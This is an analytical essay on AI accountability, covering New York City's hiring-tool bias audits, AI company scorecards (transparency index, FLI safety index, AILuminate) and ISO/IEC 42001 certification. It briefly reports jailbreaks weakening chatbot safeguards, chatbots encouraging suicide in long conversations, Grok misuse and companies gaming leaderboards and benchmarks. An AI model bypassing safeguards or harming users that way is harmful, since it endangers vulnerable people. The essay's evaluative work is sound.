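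Auditors can either test a system themselves, which is called direct assessment, or check whether the company tested it properly, which is called indirect verification. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but they base their method on indirect verification because it costs less when a company has many systems and its own audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially.

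That argument has some force for a risk assessment, which is mostly judgement. It is weaker for impact ratios, which any competent person can recalculate from the applicant records in an afternoon. An auditor who did so would lose very little independence and would no longer have to trust the company's arithmetic.

The audit has five steps. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does and how people use it. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading the original messages or watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report on whether the system met each criterion, and finally issues a certificate with the outcome.

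For Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues derive fourteen criteria:

- Eight concern the numbers. The company must define the tool, the data, the demographic groups and what counts as a good outcome for an applicant, then report the ratios and, for tools that select people, whether the gaps are statistically significant.
- Three concern governance. Somebody must be accountable for the risk of bias, have clearly defined duties and have carried them out.
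- Three concern risk assessment. The company must have completed one, identified the risks related to bias and evaluated them properly.

The more detailed sub-criteria include requirements that the law leaves out. The company must justify which outcome it counts as good, since interview rates and hiring rates can give different ratios. The person accountable for bias must also have enough influence to change the product.

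Lam and colleagues regard the governance and risk criteria as necessary for trusting the numbers. In their example, a tool shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates, one page at a time, and recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. An auditor with only the spreadsheet might count everyone on the list as selected, while one who had read the risk assessment would ask who appeared on the first page.

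This kind of criterion audit would be much better than the legal minimum, but Local Law 144 doesn't require it. A company that failed one could still satisfy the city by posting its ratios, and a competing auditor could sell just the ratio calculation to an employer that wants nothing more. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that little or nothing stops auditors from trying to win business by making their audits easy to pass, and that clients can shop around for a favourable opinion.

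### Who published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as a job seeker would. The 391 employers they searched were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or run leading internship programmes. Students spent up to thirty minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two recruitment sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

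Wright and colleagues explain why outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without a posted audit are breaking the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted an audit somewhere hard to find, or paid for one and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer above it that the law didn't cover its tool.

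Employers also have a financial reason to withhold audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year without an audit at $547,500 ($1,500 a day for 365 days). A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff's lawyers. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors also believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

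The published audits looked much better than that. Wright and colleagues counted nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, although another figure in their study implies about fifteen. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began, but it may have stopped using the tool. Selective publication would explain all of this, but so would better tools among employers that volunteer for scrutiny. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

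### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

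Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with Wright and colleagues' figures less than it seems to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios, and a single low one, perhaps for a small group, puts the audit in the 53%. All of the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, not sex alone.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could change the results. If x applicants have no recorded sex, the true selection rate for women must lie between

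(women selected) / (women who applied + x)

and

(women selected + x) / (women who applied + x).

In the earlier example, the tool selected 90 of 300 women and 40% of men, giving a published impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose there were also 100 applicants of unknown sex. The selection rate for women would be lowest if all 100 were women whom the tool rejected. It would then be 90/400 = 0.225, and the impact ratio would be 0.56. The rate would be highest if all 100 were women whom the tool selected. It would then be 190/400 = 0.475, about 19% higher than the rate for men.

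Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all came from one group, which Gerchick and colleagues concede is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is more believable, and it still gives readers reason to doubt a published ratio of 0.85.

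Other audits had little connection with real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would give every group about the same scoring rate regardless of how the real tool behaved. Several employers, including JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer, posted audits that seemed to share some underlying results. The pooling rule may well permit this, but the reports contained no explanation of the overlap.

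Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors did not apply the city's common formula consistently. Under DCWP's rule, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had read the rule differently and divided by something other than the highest rate. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer started using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish, and they often could not tell which jobs the tool was for. Given these inconsistencies and gaps, an applicant who saw a ratio of 0.95 at one company and 0.85 at another would have no good reason to prefer the first.

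Some companies drew stronger conclusions than their data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no failing results in that firm's published audits. Lam and colleagues want auditors to reach a clear verdict. Gerchick and colleagues agree in principle but want public guidelines on what justifies one.

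Gerchick and colleagues could identify these faults only because the law required employers to publish tables. But this record is easily lost. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the researchers dropped one report because it had disappeared before they saved a copy. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### How the city enforced the law

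DCWP relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP received few complaints, but this is very weak evidence of how many employers broke the law, because an applicant would have to know that software had assessed the application, suspect that nobody had audited the software, and reach the right office.

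DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which probably explains much of the difference. The rest may be because some of the law's requirements are not clear enough to serve as reliable criteria.

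Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The review therefore left out any employer that hadn't published an audit.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt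 work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. Both firms gain if employers expect stricter enforcement, so the refusals deserve as much attention as the promises.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note to clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded DCWP's budget and staff. The department's commissioner is now Samuel Levine, a more aggressive leader who previously headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in The Chief, a newspaper for city workers, describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to take precautions, including making an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

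The rules have not visibly changed. In August 2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on the law, still linked to the 2023 rule and FAQ and said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. It mentioned no amendment, fine or settlement. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144.

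Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers file their audits with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish every audit on a public website. That would solve the problem of overwritten and scattered reports. It wouldn't catch an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt, unless employers also had to declare which tools they use and why they consider themselves exempt. Until New York requires these declarations, DCWP can check whether an employer has renewed its audit only if it already knows that the employer uses such a tool.

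## Public scorecards that rank AI companies

Publishers of scorecards choose the companies themselves, ask the same questions about each one and print all the scores in one table. New York City, by contrast, gave every employer the same formula, but auditors applied it differently and the results were scattered across employers' websites. University researchers publish a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, a campaigning nonprofit grades developers' safety practices, and an industry consortium tests how chatbots answer dangerous requests. None of these groups has the legal power to demand evidence, and their only penalty for a low score is publicity. Factory managers can correct the problems their metrics reveal, but scorecard publishers work outside the company and rely on customers, journalists and legislators to insist on corrections.

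### One hundred points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. Each company received one point for every yes on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules for users and whether it reports incidents.

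Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, responded with their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents, using an AI agent as a second searcher. The agent often found material that people had missed, especially on what happens after release, but it also returned irrelevant results, so people had to check everything.

Two researchers then scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would have produced about 57% agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion and sent the scores to the companies, which could correct mistakes or disclose more. The companies' responses raised the average score by almost ten points. Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, but according to the paper, the scores were final by then.

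The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed little about how people use their models after release, earning on average 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a system in use, because whether a hundred reported failures is alarming depends on how many times people used the system.

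The index mostly measures disclosure. A company earns the point on data workers' conditions by describing their pay and protections, however poor these are. A company that rents its computers can earn the point on energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. A few questions concern conduct, such as whether the company offers the public rewards for finding faults in its model. But IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than xAI's.

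### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. The institute (FLI) published its fourth edition in July 2026, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. (Existential safety means preparation for AI that could escape human control.)

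FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and published test results. They also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. FLI converted the letter grades into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, weighting them equally.

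Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta (1.32) a D+, and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in December. Since that edition, Meta has risen, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen.

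Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, but one passage in FLI's report still gives the company a C+. Alibaba Cloud matches or beats Z.ai's letter grade in all six domains but ranks below it, because companies with the same letter can have different underlying averages. FLI keeps each of the seven experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed on a C or split between As and Fs.

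FLI's grades reflect both what companies do and what they disclose. The current harms domain includes tests of the companies' models and a record of serious incidents. xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. Most of the other domains rest on companies' documents and answers. FLI admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which an audit would check.

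FLI also campaigns. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, and one of its indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered FLI's survey. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, so removing them would probably change little. Still, a company that refuses to sign a petition is not hiding information, so it is hard to see why refusing should lower its grade for information sharing.

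### Twelve thousand hidden prompts

A third scorecard, AILuminate, tests the models directly. It is a benchmark, or standard test, that MLCommons runs with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tools for testing AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers in twelve categories, including violent crime, suicide, privacy and bad medical or legal advice. A group of specially trained language models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written guidelines, and people check a small share of these judgements. The chatbot gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each category.

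According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that, within the scope of the test, a system's risk seems no higher than that of a set of publicly available reference models. If the reference models were not updated while chatbots in general improved, a system could earn a good grade merely by being newer.

In the latest published results, cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use. Every model tested became less safe when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, but it is still a draft. The main benchmark covers English and French and has no published trend comparable to those of the other two scorecards.

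Of the three scorecards, only AILuminate runs its own tests of how models behave. But each test consists of one prompt and one reply, whereas some of the worst reported harms, such as chatbots encouraging suicide, developed over long conversations. The benchmark also doesn't cover how the company behaves, so a company that ignores every complaint could still earn a grade of Very Good.

Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which all make AI models, co-wrote the paper on AILuminate. MLCommons chose the hazards by consensus in a working group open to anyone, which probably helped companies accept the test. This open process is a weaker safeguard than the independence an accountant would need, because the developers of the tested models helped to write the criteria.

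### How weights decide the ranking

Any scorecard that combines several scores has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose firm A scores 90 for disclosure and 40 for practice, while firm B scores 50 for disclosure and 70 for practice. With equal weights, A wins:

A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65

B: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60

If disclosure counts for 30% and practice for 70%, B wins:

A: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55

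B: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70 = 64

The two firms tie when disclosure counts for 3/7 of the total, or about 43%. The publisher can change which firm wins by setting the weight above or below that figure, even though neither firm has changed.

Changing the weights can also reverse rankings based on FLI's real grades. Meta ranks above Alibaba Cloud overall, but for current harms Meta got a D- and Alibaba Cloud a C-. Converting the published letters to numbers and weighting the six domains equally gives Meta 1.05 and Alibaba Cloud 0.68. (FLI's own totals are higher because it averages the experts' grades before rounding down to a letter.) If current harms counted for half the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Meta would score 0.91 and Alibaba Cloud 1.09. A reader who cares most about harm to today's users could reasonably prefer the second ranking.

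Wan and colleagues give every question one point, which is also a choice of weights. Their index has twelve questions about how a company acquires its training data and three about accountability, so data acquisition counts four times as much. Any publisher has to choose weights, but it can release the separate scores so that readers can apply their own. Wan and colleagues publish the answer to every question, while FLI publishes grades for each domain but not for each indicator.

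### Whether the scorecards agree

Investors have faced this problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG raters. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from the two largest agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

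The economists sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope accounted for 38%. One rater might count lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out.
- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two raters might both score a firm's treatment of its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- Weight accounted for only 6%.

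Weights can reverse a ranking, as they did for firms A and B, but they explained little of the disagreement between ESG raters. Most of the disagreement arose because raters scored the same aspect of the same firm differently.

The university index and FLI's index have eight companies in common. This table ranks them among themselves:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | FLI index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
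| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two indexes is 0.79, higher than for any pair of ESG raters. But the comparison covers only eight companies, and most of the agreement comes from both indexes putting the same three at the top. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2. A customer comparing Anthropic with Mistral would find them in the same order on both indexes, while one comparing DeepSeek with xAI would find the order reversed.

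Eight companies are too few to break down the disagreement as the economists did, but the scorecards clearly differ in scope and measurement. DeepSeek earns points for transparency because it lets anyone download its model and has disclosed how long the final training run took and what hardware it used. FLI gave DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks because the company hasn't published one, while Wan and colleagues cover that subject in only a few questions.

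The two indexes measure the same subjects differently. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI points for naming the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. FLI's experts looked at whether such evaluators were independent, noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer some of them payment, and concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review. On whistleblowing, Wan and colleagues asked whether a company has disclosed a policy to protect employees who report problems. FLI also considered how companies treat such employees, and found that Meta had undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

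Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a firm influenced its scores in individual categories. FLI's method seems more exposed to this because its experts know which company they are grading and have wide discretion. A yes-or-no question about energy use leaves less room for an overall impression. FLI's broader method lets experts judge whether a policy is any good, but another panel might judge differently, while Wan and colleagues get consistent answers to narrower questions.

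### Aiming at the score

Goodhart's law applies to scorecards too, because a company can often raise its score more easily by finding out what earns points than by improving its practices. Early editions of the transparency index gave a point for almost any clear description of what a model could do. A company could earn it by writing that its language model was capable of "text generation", which customers already knew.

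LMArena (now called Arena) is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second there. The ranked version was an experimental model tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study, but such testing can inflate scores. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best result, luck alone will put that result about two standard deviations of random error above the variants' true level. If the standard deviation is ten points, the company gains about twenty points without improving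 anything. FLI used LMArena's rankings from April 2026 to help choose which companies to grade, so a distortion in one scorecard can affect another.

MLCommons tries to prevent this kind of gaming by keeping half of its test prompts secret. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, but the official test uses another 12,000 that are private. A model trained to give safe answers only to the practice prompts should do worse on the official ones. But outsiders can't check the private prompts for mistakes or bias. Testers also have to send the prompts to the model, so a company that runs its model on its own servers could in principle record them.

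For the 2025 edition of their scorecard, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, made 36 more by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and kept only nine unchanged. To earn the point for describing capabilities, a company now has to list the specific ones it aimed for in the later stages of training. The changes make empty answers less likely to earn points and let the researchers ask about newer subjects such as synthetic training data.

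However, changing the questions makes the trend hard to interpret. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the latest fall as a decline in transparency, and some of it clearly is. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Harder questions must explain some of the rest. With extra work, the researchers could also have scored the 2025 reports against the old questions, so that readers could separate the change in companies from the change in questions.

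FLI, by contrast, kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so changes in its grades are easier to follow. Companies also have more time to learn how to score well on the indicators. Because the experts set their own weights, a company can't calculate exactly how much a new policy document will raise its grade. This probably discourages some gaming, but it also makes the grades harder to reproduce.

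### Disclosing more, or declining to take part

Scorecards have led some companies to disclose more. In 2024, when the researchers first asked developers to submit reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit their index for some of these disclosures.

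There is less sign that scorecards change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to pressure companies through their reputations, but it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this in its headline, so the companies did get bad publicity. They might have retreated further without this pressure, but the index can't show whether they would have.

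The scorecards also give no redress to people whom AI has harmed. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats redress as part of accountability. Earlier editions of the transparency index included questions about justifications and appeals when a company enforced its rules against a user. Wan and colleagues replaced those with questions about enforcement statistics and regional differences. A user with a complaint can learn more about the company from the new questions, but they give the user no way to make it respond.

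Companies can also stop cooperating. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted developers that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of effort.

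A scorecard built on public documents can still include a company that refuses to help. Wan and colleagues scored six such companies, and FLI graded four that had not answered its survey. Companies can more easily block a test of the model itself. The MLCommons page of French results lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. NVIDIA also declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index and was not scored. MLCommons at least names the companies that opted out, whereas an employer in New York that never posts an audit can go unnoticed.

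## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management systems

An AI developer can ignore a scorecard's survey or forbid testers to use its model, but a company that wants a certificate has to let the certifier audit it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard for these certificates, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. The standard applies the ISO 9001 approach to the AI that an organisation develops, provides or uses. Certificates last three years and show customers that the organisation passed, but don't include a score.

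### What the standard requires

The standard has ten clauses. The first three cover preliminaries such as definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that this structure resembles that of ISO 27001, the widely used information security standard.

The organisation first decides which departments, sites and AI systems the management system will cover (its scope). It must consider whether it develops, sells or uses AI, which laws apply, and what customers and others expect. Senior managers then approve an AI policy, name the people responsible for carrying it out, and provide the money and staff.

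The organisation then carries out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the first, it works out what could keep it from meeting its objectives for AI, how likely that is and how serious it would be. In the second, it considers how a system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. For a firm that sells loan software to banks, the risk assessment might cover a model that becomes less accurate when interest rates rise, while the impact assessment would cover the people whom that model wrongly refuses. ISO 9001 requires no impact assessment, and for anyone interested in ethics this is the AI standard's most important addition.

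To address the problems it has identified, the organisation consults Annex A, which lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls include recording where training data came from, monitoring a system once it is in use, giving staff a way to report concerns, and telling users about incidents. As Mohandas explains in a guide to the annex, an organisation doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it must write a statement of applicability that justifies including or leaving out each one. For example, a firm that buys all its models from a supplier might leave out some of the controls on training data.

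Another annex suggests objectives and sources of risk. The contents page of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability among the objectives. The standard sets no required level of robustness or safety. The organisation decides this, as it does under ISO 9001.

The remaining requirements complete the plan-do-check-act loop. The organisation must measure how well the management system works, carry out internal audits at planned intervals, correct any nonconformities and report the results to senior managers, who must review them and decide what to change.

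### One certification from start to finish

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces much of both.

Suppose the firm that makes the loan software wants a certificate because a bank's purchasing department has asked for one. It applies to a certifier and proposes a scope, which could be the whole company or only the loan software. It also discloses which work it outsources and whether a consultant helped build the management system. The certifier must make sure the scope includes every process and risk that matters to the AI system. If the software runs on another company's servers, those servers can stay outside the scope, but the firm's risk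 assessment has to cover its dependence on them.

The firm must also tell the certifier in advance which records, source code or raw data it won't let the auditors see. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. This rule is sensible, but it gives the certifier a lot of discretion, and the certifier may well conclude that it can audit procedures without reading source code.

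The certifier then calculates how long the audit will take. In ISO's final draft of the rules, this calculation is based partly on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. The certifier may divide the time among its auditors but may not reduce the total.

In stage 1, the auditors read the documents on the firm's AI policy, risk assessment and management system design. They judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2 and write a report. The firm can fix any weaknesses they point out before then.

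In stage 2, the auditors check whether the firm does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records. For example, if the firm's procedure requires an analyst to compare the software's error rates for men and women every quarter, and the auditors find no comparison for the last two quarters, they record a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, because at the next visit they would be auditing their own advice. The firm has to find the cause itself, which might be that the analyst changed jobs and nobody took over the task.

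A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected every major nonconformity. If that takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the certifier must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the firm needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so it can receive its certificate before correcting known minor faults.

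Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification, which can come within a week of the on-site audit. A certificate held by Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that makes equipment and software for hearing clinics, lists 2 April 2026 as the last day of the on-site audit and 9 April as the decision date.

### Visits and renewal

Auditdata's certifier must return by 9 April 2027 because the rules require the first surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits must take place at least once a calendar year. They are smaller than the original audit and cover representative parts of the system. In the third year, the certifier carries out a recertification audit, which also considers complaints and the system's performance since the last certificate.

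Between visits, a certified firm must promptly tell its certifier about anything that may affect the system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in NABCB's checklist include new owners, new key managers, a different scope and major changes to the management system or its processes, but not a new AI model. A firm that follows its usual procedures when it replaces its model could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. If the loan software firm releases a new model every month, it will have released twelve by the next yearly audit, and the auditors will probably look at the records for only a few.

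The surveillance audits still make the certificate an ex-post control, and a more regular one than AstraZeneca's single audit. They cover how the firm has run its systems during the year, including whether it monitored them and what it did about complaints. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. If an auditor learned that the loan software had refused hundreds of qualified applicants, they should therefore ask which procedure was supposed to prevent it. But the auditor may not find out if the firm hasn't noticed the problem.

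### Who may issue certificates

ISO/IEC 42006 came out nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certifiers had no international rules specific to AI. National accreditors moved at different speeds. The American accreditor, ANAB, approved the certifier Schellman in 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. The British accreditor approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026, according to CEPA, a think tank. BSI has since added an American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones. In September, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

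The strictest of the new rules concern conflicts of interest, though clients still choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. If a consultancy with ties to the certifier advised the client, the usual safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. Certifiers also can't outsource certification audits or advertise that certification will be easier with a particular consultant.

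An individual auditor needs:

- education or professional training at university level
- four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI
- 24 hours of training in auditing
- experience of at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems within the past five years.

These requirements suit an auditor who checks whether a firm followed its procedures. One year of AI-related work is very little preparation for judging whether an impact assessment has missed something, especially at a company that trains its own models. Audit teams can bring in technical experts, which should help. An audit team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough. A team leader in 2026 may therefore never have audited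 an AI management system.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate means that auditors found, from a sample of evidence, that an organisation's management system met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope. The auditors are also supposed to establish that the system is effective and that the organisation has achieved its objectives, but the organisation chooses those objectives itself. Two makers of loan software could both meet their objectives and receive the same certificate, even if one aimed to keep the difference in error rates between men and women below two percentage points and the other aimed to answer customers' emails within a day.

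An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't mean that any model is fair, safe or accurate. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the holder may not put the certifier's mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Product certification is separate and has its own rules. ISO allows product certifiers to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice, but somebody would still have to write requirements for the product.

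Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from a Malaysian technology company, says that the company's certified framework lets business customers "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that can take months. A bank that skipped its review for this reason would know that Aventra has procedures for managing AI, but not how often the product makes mistakes or whether those mistakes fall mainly on one group of people. A certificate could reasonably replace the part of the review that covers policies and responsibilities, and the bank could use the time saved to test the product.

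### What different holders put in scope

Each organisation chooses the scope of its certificate, so two certificates can cover very different things. Auditdata's covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", as well as in consulting and internal processes. This seems mainly to describe how Auditdata's own staff use AI. A clinic would have to ask whether the certificate also covers AI features in the software it buys.

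The certificate held by Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), a Californian company that runs customer loyalty programmes, has almost the opposite scope. BSI certified the company's system for managing one portfolio of AI agents that it sells to clients. The announcement concerns those products, so the certificate may not extend to the AI tools the company's staff use. Aventra, by contrast, says its certificate covers its operations, technology infrastructure and core business applications.

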